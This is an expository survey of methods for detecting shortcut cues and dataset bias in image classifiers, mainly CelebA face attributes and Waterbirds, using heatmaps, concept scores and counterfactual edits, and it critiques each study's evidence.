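Two recent experiments gave conflicting results on whether a heatmap can reveal a cue that isn't in the picture. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) put a red square in the corner of the sheep pictures in a training set, but not in the test pictures. The network often mistook the test sheep for cows. A Grad-CAM map of one such mistake did not reveal the square. The paper found the square by identifying the training image that most influenced the answer and mapping which of its pixels mattered.

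*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a similar test with a small white marker in the top left corner of every car picture used in training. On test pictures with the marker, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map was at the marker 100% of the time. On pictures without it, the brightest point was still in that corner 92% of the time. For a plain gradient map, the figures were 96% and 56%. The book warns that such tools expose a shortcut "only if you know to check".

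A bright empty corner would suggest a planted marker but not prove there was one, because the CelebA networks that Zhang, Bieri and Günther studied also produced bright corners, apparently as a substitute for a constant. The two experiments may differ because of which class the map explains, since the sheep map explained a mistake and the shortcut belonged to the other class. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise using images that contain the suspected cue and explaining the class associated with it.

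Lipstick is an easier case than a watermark, because a face without lipstick still has lips, which FaceX can score. A face without eyeglasses or earrings has no region for them, so if a classifier treats their absence as evidence, FaceX can show this only indirectly, through the eyes or ears.

### Information that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that heatmaps contain more information about a hidden bias than people can see in them. For each planted cue, they trained 100 biased and 100 normal classifiers on simple pictures of shapes. They used explanations from 70 of each to train another network to tell whether an explanation came from a biased classifier. They then tested this network on explanations from the remaining 30 of each, where guessing would be right half the time.

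Given heatmaps, the network was right 72% to 83% of the time on flat shapes (the dSprites dataset) and 99% to 100% of the time on rendered 3D shapes. On the 3D shapes, it was right at least 98% of the time even when the image lacked the cue and came from a class that had never been associated with it. People saw no obvious sign of the bias in those heatmaps.

Cardozo and colleagues also found a weakness in the similarity measures of the earlier study. When they replaced the heatmaps with random noise, the measure for known cues still gave a score of 0.965, compared with 1.000 for perfect heatmaps. In the same test, their own measure gave noise 0.51, almost exactly chance level. The figures in the tag table may therefore be a poor guide to how visible the tag was.

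But this result does not give an auditor a way to find an unknown bias. The network learned to recognise the effect of a cue from 70 classifiers in which the researchers had planted that cue, so an auditor would already need to know what to suspect to assemble such a collection. The pictures were also much simpler than photographs of faces.

*Hide and Seek* (2026) looked for a similar hidden trace in CelebA. The researchers added a coloured block to some of the training images, using a different colour for each class. They trained a separate classifier for each share of marked images, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. For each classifier, they averaged the size of the explanation scores for 26 ordinary concepts, none of which was the block. This average rose with the share of marked images (correlation 0.85). For 103 concepts in COCO-Stuff, the correlation was 0.82.

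The researchers take this as a sign that the block was replacing real concepts. But that should lower those concepts' scores, so the reason for the rise is unclear. An auditor would also have only one classifier and no series to compare it with.

### Searching through the classifier's mistakes

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, May 2026) presents a method meant to find a bias without labels for the suspected attribute. The method uses only a trained classifier and images with the correct class labels. The researchers developed it partly on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds. In training, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land, while in testing the background is random.

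The idea is that mistakes reveal shortcuts. A waterbird that the classifier misses still has the beak and feathers of a waterbird, so what it lacks is probably the water. A landbird that the classifier calls a waterbird probably has water behind it. For each class, the method works as follows:

1. Collect the images that the classifier assigns to the class, cut them into patches, and record the activity that each patch produces in the last layer before the class scores.
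2. Break this activity down into a small number of *concepts*, which are patterns that can only be added together, never subtracted. The patches with the most of a concept show what it represents.
3. Collect the class's missed images and false alarms.
4. For each mistake, change the activity $a$ slightly in the direction that reduces the error $L$, leaving the classifier itself unchanged:

$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L$$

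5. Check which concepts this correction switches on or off.

The bias score of concept $k$ is the average of two shares:

$$S_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(E^{\text{missed}}_k + E^{\text{false alarm}}_k\big)$$

$E^{\text{missed}}_k$ is the share of missed images in which the correction switches the concept on, minus the share in which it switches the concept off. $E^{\text{false alarm}}_k$ is the share of false alarms in which the correction switches the concept off, minus the share in which it switches the concept on. For example, if the correction adds "sea" to 70 of 100 missed waterbirds and removes it from 60 of 100 false alarms, with no changes in the other direction, the score is 0.65. Vitry and colleagues flag concepts that score above 0.55.

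To check the flagged concepts, they computed how strongly each one correlates with the planted attribute. They also removed the flagged concepts from the network's activity and measured accuracy in the worst group, meaning the combination of class and planted attribute that the classifier handles worst. For CelebA, the task was to recognise blond hair, with a planted correlation to gender:

| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
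|---|---|---|
| Flagged concepts per classifier | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Mean correlation with planted attribute, flagged concepts | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Mean correlation, other concepts | 0.154 | 0.124 |
| Worst-group accuracy, unchanged classifier | 45.9% | 43.4% |
| After removing flagged concepts | 63.8% | 53.8% |
| After removing as many random concepts | 43.7% | 45.4% |

(The correlations are absolute values, averaged over the statistically significant ones.)

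The method works well on Waterbirds. The patches for the flagged concepts mostly showed vegetation for landbirds and open water for waterbirds. Removing those concepts raised worst-group accuracy by about 18 points, while removing random concepts did not help, which is some evidence that the classifier relied on the flagged concepts.

The results for coloured digits are mixed. Each digit had its own colour in 95% of the training images, and the flagged concepts correlated with colour at about 0.40 to 0.48. But removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on the images used for the audit. Vitry and colleagues suggest that colour and shape were too entangled to separate. No run flagged a concept for the digit 9, whose colour was grey.

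They also tested classifiers trained on digits without a colour bias. The method still flagged an average of 1.4 or 2.1 concepts per classifier, again depending on the audit images, although these had almost no correlation with colour. No flagged concept scored above 0.7, so a stricter threshold would have avoided the false alarms but might have missed real biases. An auditor with an unfamiliar classifier wouldn't know which threshold to use.

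### Gender without a single region

CelebA was the hardest case. No flagged concept correlated with gender above 0.4. The patches showed lips and facial hair, eyes with make-up, foreheads and hairlines, the length and texture of hair, and dark backgrounds. The dark backgrounds correlated with being male at 0.318, even though they are not part of the face. Vitry and colleagues conclude that gender is spread over several parts of the picture, so a method based on small patches can't represent it as one concept.

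Some of the flagged concepts may not be biases. One flagged for "blond" is long blond hair, which is partly the correct evidence. The reasoning about mistakes holds only if a missed image has all the real features of its class, but an image of a person with dark blond hair shows only weak evidence of the class. If the classifier misses that image, correcting the mistake would add "blond hair", and the score would count this as a sign of bias.

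The improvement in accuracy is also less clear than for Waterbirds. Most of the flagged concepts that Vitry and colleagues illustrate count towards "not blond", so removing them could make the classifier predict "blond" more often for everyone. That would improve accuracy on blond men, probably the worst group, whether or not the concepts were related to gender. The test set contains only 180 blond men, so a gain of 10.4 points in that group would be about 19 photographs.

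*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automates the search further. It maps the relations between concepts inside an ImageNet classifier and flags a concept if the classifier uses it for a class but the two rarely appear together in an unbiased setting. Its examples include suspected shortcuts for freight cars and hummingbirds. This criterion works for objects because people broadly agree on what belongs with a freight car. For a label like Male or Attractive, someone would first have to decide what an unbiased set of faces looks like.

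## Do class summaries show more than a table of label correlations?

CelebA's 40 labels form 780 pairs, and a computer can calculate all their correlations in seconds without processing any photographs. Park and He's table already shows that Smiling and High Cheekbones tend to appear together. A sceptic could therefore object that similar class maps for these two labels only repeat the table and require more computation.

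A table of label correlations describes the data, while an explanation is supposed to describe the classifier, which may rely on only some of the correlated attributes. Ravuru and Srivastava's tests on text suggested this, as did the FaceX experiment that planted smiles and necklaces together.

This reply works only if explanations pick out the right attributes. A class summary improves on the table only if it reveals a cue that has no label or helps readers predict something about the classifier that they couldn't predict from the correlations, such as which faces it will misclassify.

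### Comparing the evidence for pairs of labels

Zhang, Wang and Zhu (2018), in *Examining CNN Representations With Respect To Dataset Bias*, tested a summary of a classifier directly against a method that used labels alone. Their classifier was AlexNet, a network from 2012 that is now long outdated. They trained one copy on cropped CelebA faces and another on SUN, a set of 14,000 scene photographs, and then looked for pairs of labels that used the same evidence:

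1. Run a training image through the network and record the values $x$ in the feature maps of an early layer. They used the first, where the grid is finest and positions are most precise.
2. For each label $i$, take the gradient of its score $Y_i$ with respect to these values. Near this one image, the score is a weighted sum:

$$Y_i \approx v_i \cdot x + \beta_i$$

3. Set most of the weights to zero, keeping a small number that reproduce the score well. The same positions stay in use for every image. The remaining weights $v_i$ are the label's evidence pattern.
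4. Compare the patterns of two labels by their cosine:

$$\varpi_{ij} = \frac{v_i \cdot v_j}{\lVert v_i\rVert\,\lVert v_j\rVert}$$

5. Repeat this for every training image that has at least one of the two labels, which gives a distribution of cosines.

A cosine near 1 means the same features count for both labels, and a cosine near −1 means the features that count for one label count against the other. The pattern has a separate weight for each channel at each position, so two labels can depend on the same part of the face and still have a cosine near 0.

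The next step is to compare these cosines with what people expect. The researchers judged 597 of the 780 CelebA pairs. They marked 549 as unrelated, 18 as probably positive, 21 as probably negative and 9 as definitely negative, such as black hair and blond hair. For each category, the mean and variance of the cosines over all its pairs define a bell curve $P$. The distribution $Q$ for a particular pair should resemble this curve, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far it departs from it:

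$$\mathrm{KL} = \int P(\varpi)\,\log\frac{P(\varpi)}{Q(\varpi)}\,d\varpi$$

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same. A pair with a high divergence can be a *failure mode*, in which the network has linked two labels it shouldn't have, or a *blind spot*, in which it has missed a link. Suppose unrelated pairs have a mean cosine of 0.05, but Black Hair and Smiling have one of 0.4. That pair is a failure mode, and the network will probably make mistakes on faces with only one of the two labels. If probably positive pairs average 0.35 and one of them averages only 0.1, that pair is a blind spot.

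The expected relationships are partly matters of opinion. Three of the five blind spots in the CelebA network were missing links between Attractive and earrings, necklaces and neckties. An auditor worried about stereotypes might be glad that the network hadn't learned these links. Zhang, Wang and Zhu acknowledge that some relationships, such as the one between lipstick and rosy cheeks, are debatable, and suggest leaving them out. The method also takes its bell curves from the network under test, assuming the network has learned most pairs well. If the network wrongly mixed the evidence for most pairs, the method would treat this as normal.

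Wearing Lipstick was among the four labels with the highest divergence, although the network's error rate for it was 8.1%, below the average of 11.1%. When the researchers covered the mouth in photographs of two faces, or pasted another mouth over it, the lipstick score barely changed. This directly tests whether the network relies on the mouth, although two faces are a very small sample. On those faces, the score depended mostly on something other than the lips, which neither the network's accuracy nor a table of label correlations would reveal.

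### Does the network's bias follow the bias in the labels?

Zhang, Wang and Zhu then planted biases of different strengths in 70 networks. They chose ten pairs of labels in each dataset and, for each pair, removed a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the images on which the two labels disagreed. For the scenes, they skipped the one-quarter level.

Divergence usually fell as the planted bias weakened, but not in proportion, and label pairs differed greatly. A small bias between Heavy Makeup and Pointy Nose led to very high divergence, while a small bias between Male and Oval Face had little effect. The researchers conclude that networks are more sensitive to some label biases than to others.

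This is plausible, but removing the same share of images doesn't produce the same correlation in every pair. Suppose each label applies to half the faces. If the correlation between them is 0.2, removing a quarter of the images where only one label applies raises it to 0.33. If it is −0.2, the same removal raises it only to −0.06. Male and Oval Face probably start with a negative correlation, since Park and He's clustering groups Oval Face with make-up and jewellery. For that pair, removing a small share of the images may have weakened a bias instead of creating one.

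The paper also gives a reason why labels may be a poor guide. Suppose a network recognises moustaches by what moustached faces have in common, and treats all other faces as a miscellaneous group. The proportion of moustached faces that are male would then matter much more than the make-up of the other group, but a correlation coefficient combines the two into one number.

### Predicting where the classifier fails

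The most useful comparison concerns mistakes. For each failure mode, Zhang, Wang and Zhu predicted which combination of labels the network would handle badly, and measured how much accuracy dropped on test images with that combination. The rival method used only the labels. It took the rarest combination for each pair and ranked the pairs by the entropy of their labels. These are the average drops in accuracy, in percentage points:

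| Predicted failure modes | Labels alone | Network's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, top 5 | 13.73 | 33.59 |
| CelebA, top 10 | 10.37 | 25.85 |
| CelebA, top 25 | 8.45 | 17.83 |
| SUN, top 40 | 27.47 | 29.68 |
| SUN, top 50 | 23.67 | 26.87 |

For the top five combinations on CelebA, the network's accuracy fell from 73.81% to 40.22%. Finding such faces in advance is useful, but on the scenes the method was only two or three points better than the labels.

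The labels-only method also seems to have been a weak baseline. According to the paper, it ranked the pairs with the highest entropy first, but entropy is highest when all the combinations are about equally common, so the ranking favours pairs in which even the rarest combination has many training examples. A sceptic would more naturally look for strong correlations and very rare combinations, but the paper doesn't test a ranking based on those. The winning method also used 597 human judgements, which the labels-only method did not have. The experiment does show that the network's evidence can predict its mistakes, but the 20-point gap probably overstates the advantage over a well-designed label table.

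### Measuring the overlap between two heatmaps

Serianni and colleagues revisited the question in March 2025 with newer networks and Grad-CAM. Their measure, Attention-IoU, scores the overlap between two maps $M_1$ and $M_2$. Each map is first divided by its total, so that its values add up to 1, which is written $\widehat M$. Then

$$B(M_1, M_2) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} (\widehat M_1)_{ij}\,(\widehat M_2)_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} \left(\dfrac{(\widehat M_1)_{ij} + (\widehat M_2)_{ij}}{2}\right)^2}$$

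Identical maps score 1, and maps with no overlap score 0. Ordinary intersection over union needs at least one map with a sharp outline, but this version works with two heatmaps that have gradual shading. Multiplying a map by a constant or enlarging both maps together doesn't change the score.

Take three invented maps with only three regions each:

| | Mouth | Eyes | Hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
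| Wearing Lipstick | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Blond Hair | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

For Male and Wearing Lipstick, the products add up to 0.12 + 0.24 + 0 = 0.36. The average of the two maps is 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and the squares of these values add up to 0.42, so the score is 0.36/0.42 ≈ 0.86. For Male and Blond Hair, the score is 0.28/0.42 ≈ 0.67, even though one map is brightest at the eyes and the other at the hair.

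Moderate scores therefore indicate less similarity than they seem to. If two maps are equally concentrated and have a cosine of $c$, the score is $2c/(1+c)$, so a cosine of 0.5 gives a score of 0.67. Among the CelebA labels, the lowest score with Male was 0.63, for Black Hair, so 0.63 is a more realistic baseline than 0.

The formula has two uses. The *heatmap score* compares the maps of two labels on the same image and averages the result over all the images. The *mask score* compares a label's map with the outline of a region, such as the mouth or the hair. (*SegDebias*, a method for reducing bias in models that link images and text, also reports a score called Attention-IoU. *SegDebias* (2025) computes it differently, by keeping only the brightest patches that together hold half of the attention, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.)

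Serianni and colleagues first checked the mask score on Waterbirds, training 20 networks at each level of bias. When half the birds of each kind had the matching background, the mask score for the bird's outline was 0.72 and accuracy in the worst group was 0.81. When every bird had the matching background, they fell to 0.42 and 0.21. The score lost about 42% of its value and accuracy lost about 74%, although the paper describes the two declines as almost exactly proportional. Still, they fell together, which is good evidence that the score responds to reliance on the background.

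However, the Waterbirds results don't establish that class summaries show more than a table of label correlations. The researchers set the correlation between bird and background, and both the score and the accuracy followed it, so a label table would have predicted the same order.

### Five labels compared with Male

CelebA is a better test because its labels have many different relationships with Male. Serianni and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on CelebAMask-HQ to predict all 40 labels, and compared each label's heatmaps with those for Male. The correlations below are absolute values, and are between the networks' predictions:

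| Label | Correlation with Male | Heatmap score with Male |
|---|---|---|
| Wearing Lipstick | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Mustache | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Wavy Hair | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Blond Hair | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.26 | 0.86 |

Across the 40 labels, the heatmap score clearly tends to rise with the correlation, so for many labels the class summaries may add little to a table of correlations. Wearing Lipstick has both the highest correlation and the highest score. Any new information must come from labels that depart from the trend, such as Eyeglasses and Mustache, which lie well above it, and Wavy Hair, which lies below. These departures appear in more than one type of network, since the five labels kept their relative positions when the researchers switched to EfficientNetV2.

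Correlations between a classifier's predictions already reflect what the classifier does, so they are not quite the same as a table of label correlations. Label correlations for the full CelebA training set can be calculated from counts in other papers. The group sizes in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) give a correlation of −0.31 between Blond Hair and Male. The shares in *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering what image models represent, give correlations with Male of 0.20 for Eyeglasses and 0.24 for Mustache.

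The label figures for hair and glasses are close to those for the predictions, but the label figure for moustaches is less than half the predicted one. One likely reason is that training gave extra weight to rare labels, which would make the networks predict moustaches for more men. Here, counting the networks' predictions reveals something that the label table doesn't, without any heatmaps.

### The false alarm for eyeglasses

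Eyeglasses has the weakest correlation with Male of the five, but a heatmap score of 0.86. Serianni and colleagues suspected that the score was high because the networks use different cues in the same place for the two labels. Glasses sit over the eyes, and the heatmaps for Male were brightest around the eyes, eyebrows and mouth. The high score therefore may not mean that the networks use gender to detect glasses, or glasses to judge gender.

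To check this, they trained new networks to predict Male, some using only faces with glasses and others using only faces without. They reasoned that if the two labels shared features, those features would still help predict gender and the eye region would stay bright. The two sets of heatmaps differed starkly. On faces with glasses, the map for Male was bright mainly at the mouth. They conclude that glasses cover the parts of the eyes that reveal gender, and that the high score does not indicate a bias.

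This is probably right, but the test has a gap. According to *SwordBench*, about 79% of the CelebA faces with glasses are labelled Male, so a network could use the glasses themselves as a weak sign of gender. If every training face has glasses, they no longer help predict gender, so the new network won't use them, whether or not the original network did. The networks trained without glasses are more informative because they can't have learned to associate glasses with gender. If they still highlight the eyes, there must be other evidence of gender there.

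The example only partly supports the sceptic. The heatmap score differed from the label correlation, but the difference was misleading, and it took another round of training to discover this. An auditor who treated every departure from the trend as a hidden bias would have reported a bias that wasn't there.

### Moustaches and one-way relationships

Class summaries have a more genuine advantage for the Mustache label. In the CelebA training set, 99.96% of the faces with a moustache are labelled Male, but only about 10% of the men have one. Being female therefore almost rules out a moustache, while being male is only weak evidence for one.

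Serianni and colleagues split the heatmap scores by the correct labels:

| Faces | Heatmap score, Mustache and Male |
|---|---|
| Not Male | 0.94 |
| Male, no moustache | 0.82 |
| Male, moustache | 0.84 |

The maps for the two labels nearly coincide on women's faces. The researchers conclude that the networks rely heavily on gender to rule out a moustache on these faces, and rely on it less for men's faces, where gender doesn't determine whether there is a moustache.

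Shared location can't easily explain this difference. Women and clean-shaven men both have a bare upper lip, so the two groups should have similar scores if the networks used only the lip. However, the map for Male also changes between men and women, because it shows the evidence for whichever answer the network gives. Part of the difference could therefore come from that map instead of the one for Mustache.

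A table of label correlations can also show the one-way relationship if it gives the share of faces with each label that also have the other, not just a coefficient. But the table can't show whether the classifier uses that relationship. The scores suggest that the classifier does, and on which faces.

### Changing the correlation and training again

Blond Hair and Wavy Hair are the best labels to compare because both describe hair and have similar correlations with Male. Their heatmap scores are 0.72 and 0.65. The main difference is that the maps for Blond Hair are brighter around the eyes and nose.

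Serianni and colleagues considered two explanations. One is that Wavy Hair has less reliable labels. The networks also predict it less well, with a normalised average precision of 0.80 compared with 0.96 for Blond Hair, so its heatmaps may be less informative. The other is that an unlabelled property links blond hair with gender. They tested this by changing the training data:

1. Divide the training faces into four groups, according to whether they have the hair label and whether they have the label Male.
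2. Select faces from each group so that the correlation between the two labels takes a chosen value between −0.5 and −0.1, while the total number of faces stays the same.
3. Train new networks on each selection.
4. Measure the heatmap score on the validation images.

They summarised the results with Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently two quantities put pairs of results in the same order. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree as often as they disagree. For Wavy Hair, the heatmap score fell as the correlation with Male weakened. Tau was 0.785, which means about 89% of pairs agreed if there were no ties. For Blond Hair, tau was 0.007, so the score showed almost no trend.

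Two labels with nearly the same correlation reacted in opposite ways when that correlation changed. Neither a label table nor a summary of the original classifier showed this. As with eyeglasses, the information came from retraining, which takes far more computation than drawing a heatmap and requires access to the training data.

### Is there a hidden cue behind blond hair?

Serianni and colleagues infer that Blond Hair may have an unlabelled *confounder*, a third property associated with both labels. They don't identify it, but hair length is an obvious candidate, since CelebA has no label for it. *DDB* (2025), which presents a method for balancing training data with generated images, gives long hair as an example of a spurious cue for blond hair. *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (2022) found that a CelebA gender classifier did worse on men with a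 larger area of visible hair. Vitry and colleagues also flagged a concept involving hair length.

Balancing two labels can leave a third cue in place. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) showed this with handwritten digits in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*. They added coloured noise to each image, usually in a colour that matched the answer, and then balanced the training set so that colour and answer were independent. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 38.0% to 83.6%. When the images also contained a small green cross whose position was correlated with the answer, worst-group accuracy after the same balancing was only 55.5%. When the colour depended jointly on the answer and the other factor, it was 0%.

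However, a hidden cue can explain the flat score only if it goes with blond hair among people of the same gender, for example because blond women wear their hair longer than dark-haired women. Suppose instead that long hair goes with blond hair only because women tend to have both. The correlation between long and blond hair is then the product of their correlations with Male. If long hair's correlation with Male is −0.8, weakening blond hair's from −0.5 to −0.1 cuts the correlation between long and blond hair from 0.4 to 0.08. Hair length would then be much less useful for predicting blond hair, and the heatmap score should have moved. The resampling test gives no evidence on whether any hidden cue goes with blond hair within a gender.

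The flat score may also have nothing to do with a hidden cue. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez, 2026) argues that heatmaps for blond hair and gender inevitably overlap because both involve the hair. This would be the same problem as with eyeglasses, and changing the correlation wouldn't remove it. Wavy Hair also involves the hair, and its score did change, but that could be because waves are harder to recognise than blond hair. In the earlier calculation with two cues, a classifier relies more on the other cue as the correlation rises only if the label's own cue is unclear, so Wavy Hair should be more sensitive to the correlation.

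An experiment by Medina and colleagues supports their view. They trained a classifier for blond hair alongside one for gender, and penalised the first whenever its Grad-CAM maps resembled those of the second. These are the results on CelebA:

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.56% | 39.63% |
| GroupDRO, balanced groups | 91.94% | 84.07% |
| Balanced groups and overlap penalty | 91.19% | 84.07% |

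Adding a penalty for overlapping heatmaps did no better than GroupDRO, a training method that gives more weight to whichever group has the largest error. A stricter, pixel-by-pixel penalty did slightly worse, at 82.59%. If the overlap mainly reflected harmful reliance on gender, reducing it should have helped more.

The low figure for ordinary training is evidence that blond-hair classifiers don't use hair colour alone. Something associated with gender also affects their answers. It may not be a separate confounder, though, because gender itself is visible in several parts of the picture, as Vitry and colleagues concluded. Delzer and Bender also found that using gender as the planted cue made the heatmaps harder to sort into clear groups.

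Serianni and colleagues conclude from their result that methods that rebalance the data might work poorly for blond hair, because the bias comes from a hidden confounder. The evidence mostly contradicts this. Idrissi and colleagues discarded training photographs until all four groups were as small as the group of blond men, which has 1,387 photographs. Worst-group accuracy rose from 79.7% to 85.6%, with standard deviations of 3.7 and 2.3 points. Balancing the groups also helped in the study by Medina and colleagues. Idrissi and colleagues started from a much higher figure, probably in part because they selected even the ordinary networks for good worst-group accuracy.

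These results are compatible with a flat heatmap score. The resampling test stopped at a correlation of −0.1, while Idrissi and colleagues removed the correlation completely. The heatmap score is also an average over all faces, and blond men make up less than 1% of the CelebA training set. If the validation images had the same proportion, a classifier could change its treatment of blond men entirely and barely affect the average. It could also switch from hair length to hair colour while still relying on the same part of the image.

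Labelling hair length on a few thousand faces could settle whether it is the hidden cue. If blond hair and long hair go together among women, the next step would be to balance the training set for hair length as well as gender and repeat the test. A drop in the heatmap score would support hair length as the confounder. If the score stayed near 0.72, shared location would be the better explanation.

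## How can one check that the classifier relies on the correlated attribute?

A class summary can only suggest that a classifier relies on an attribute, because correlated features change together in the photographs it is based on. Most CelebA faces with lipstick also have heavy makeup, so a classifier that uses the lips and one that uses eye shadow can produce nearly the same scores. Telling them apart requires an *intervention*, which means changing one feature, leaving the rest of the face alone, and checking whether the score changes.

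Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the average effect of a feature $C$ on a classifier's output $f(I)$ as

$$\mathrm{CaCE} = E\big[f(I)\mid do(C=1)\big] - E\big[f(I)\mid do(C=0)\big]$$

$do(C=1)$ means the experimenter adds the feature to the image instead of picking images that already have it. Without the $do$, the formula for blond hair would compare blond people with everyone else, and the two groups also differ in gender and make-up.

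Their simplest example is a network that tells horizontal bars from vertical ones. In training, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical bars were red. With enough training pictures, the network learned to ignore colour, and recolouring a bar didn't change its answer. Yet TCAV, the concept-scoring method described earlier, gave colour the maximum score of 1.0. It gave the same score when 99% of the horizontal bars and 1% of the vertical bars were red. In that case, recolouring had an effect of 0.58, which showed that the network partly relied on colour.

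They found the same pattern with blond hair in CelebA gender classifiers. Since nobody can dye the hair in an existing photograph, they used an image generator, StarGAN, to change it:

| Blond women / blond men in training | Effect of changing hair colour | Difference between blond and other faces | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.049 | 0.152 | 0.755 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.176 | 0.376 | 0.953 |
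| 95% / 5% | 0.468 | 0.642 | 0.978 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.523 | 0.752 | 1.000 |

TCAV scores and the effects are on different scales, so their sizes can't be compared directly. But an auditor who saw 0.755 in the first row would probably suspect that the classifier relies strongly on hair colour, even though changing the colour moved the output by only about five percentage points. Goyal and colleagues argue that class-level explanations are much more prone to this mistake than explanations of single images, because they pool images in which the features are correlated.

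### The same person with and without make-up

John and colleagues followed up their class summary with a small test of this kind. Their gender map was brightest at the corners of the eyes, although they had expected it to be brightest around the mouth, jaw and cheeks, where facial hair and bone structure differ. To check whether eye make-up was the reason, they compared a few internet pictures of people with and without it.

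The network's confidence in "male" fell whenever a man wore eye make-up. Its confidence in "female" fell for women without make-up, though generally by less. Some answers flipped, especially for East Asian men. In the two photographs of one woman, the confidence in "female" was 0.06 and 0.98.

These are large changes, but two photographs of the same person can also differ in lighting, expression and camera angle. Someone who puts on eye make-up may also make up their lips and skin. A second photograph with the same make-up would have shown how much the score varies when the make-up doesn't change. Pairs that differed only in lipstick would have tested whether the eyes mattered in particular.

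### Adding a black frame to skin lesions

Inserting a suspicious object into an image is often easier than removing one. *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach* (Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch, 2020) takes this approach with a network that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. Its method, GEBI, first searches for suspicious objects by clustering, much as SpRAy does, but it clusters each heatmap together with its photograph, after compressing the heatmap to 20 numbers and the photograph to 10.

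This produced four clusters. One contained mostly pictures with black frames, which some skin microscopes leave around the image, and another contained many pictures with rulers. Clustering compressed heatmaps alone put pictures with black frames in every cluster.

They then added black frames, rulers and red circles to 884 lesion pictures, one kind of mark at a time. The red circles served as a comparison, because they don't occur naturally in the datasets. These are the changes in the network's output, in percentage points:

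| Added mark | Malignant, average | Malignant, largest | Benign, average | Benign, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black frame | 30.77 | 62.43 | 32.04 | 63.66 |
| Ruler | 2.21 | 22.01 | 1.23 | 19.91 |
| Red circle | 2.27 | 15.51 | 1.50 | 12.78 |

With the frame, the network called 228 benign lesions malignant, up from 31 without it. Mikołajczyk and colleagues give the increase of 197 as 22.29% of the 884 lesions. They also describe the 884 as a mix of malignant and benign lesions, in which case the share of benign lesions that switched would be higher.

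A ruler changed the network's output about as much as a red circle, a mark the network had never seen in training, so on average there is no sign that the network had learned anything special about rulers. The intervention supported only one of the two suspicions that the clusters had raised.

But a frame changes far more of the picture than a circle, so a frame of the same size in another colour would have been a fairer comparison. The experiment also doesn't show where the sensitivity came from, since a network could react to black borders even if they were no more common around malignant lesions in its training data.

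### Editing faces with a generator

Youth or a beard is harder to add to a picture of a face than a black frame. In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) therefore used a generative adversarial network, a program that learns to turn a list of random numbers into a realistic picture. They tested a classifier that predicted CelebA's Smiling label with 89.3% accuracy. It wrongly reported a smile on 19.0% of the unsmiling faces with heavy makeup, but on only 12.3% of those without. The makeup, or something that goes with it, might have caused the difference.

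To edit an attribute, they looked for a direction $d$ in the space of number lists that separated 800 faces with the attribute from 800 without it. They then generated a face $G(z)$ from a list $z$, generated an altered face $G(z+d)$, and averaged the change in the classifier's score over many faces:

$$S = E\big[f(G(z+d)) - f(G(z))\big]$$

Changes in opposite directions cancel in this average, so they also counted the switches from "smiling" to "not smiling" separately from the reverse.

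The check is difficult because the generator learns from the same correlated faces as the classifier. Denton and colleagues balanced Smiling and Male when they looked for each direction, and the mouths in the edited pictures kept their expression. But adding or removing heavy makeup sometimes also changed the hair or the beard. A large $S$ can therefore mean that the classifier responds to makeup or to something else that the edit changed. Denton and colleagues proposed asking people which changes they could see, but left this for later work.

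*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* took up both parts of the problem in 2020. Its generator made faces look more masculine when it shortened the hair. The remedy was to remove from each direction the part that points along the others. For a direction $d$ and one unwanted direction $n$ of length 1, the corrected direction is

$$d' = d - (d\cdot n)\,n$$

For example, if $d$ is (0.8, 0.6) and $n$ is (0, 1), then $d'$ is (0.8, 0). With this correction, shorter hair no longer made the faces look more masculine.

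The researchers did not trust the correction by itself, so they paid people to rate every generated face for gender, age, make-up and five other properties, collecting 520,000 ratings for 13,000 faces. They based the analysis on these ratings rather than on the attributes the generator was meant to produce, and adjusted statistically for any remaining differences. Even so, they later suspected that earrings, which they hadn't rated, might have affected the results.

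### Have newer editors solved the problem?

Image generators have improved greatly since then, but their edits still change correlated attributes. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed the apparent sex of people in CelebA photographs with a diffusion model that follows written editing instructions. The model tended to remove make-up when it altered feminine features. Five people checked 720 edited pairs, and only 230 passed. The annotators' instructions allowed changes in make-up, so an audit of a lipstick classifier couldn't use these pairs to separate the effect of make-up from that of gender.

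Other editors have the opposite problem. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) compares one method that pasted unnatural-looking facial hair onto women with another that left the face unchanged when an edit went against CelebA's correlations. An auditor using the second method could mistake a failed edit for evidence that the classifier does not rely on beards. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) instead trains its editor on Male, Wearing Lipstick, Bald and Wearing Hat together, to make editing one attribute less likely to change the others.

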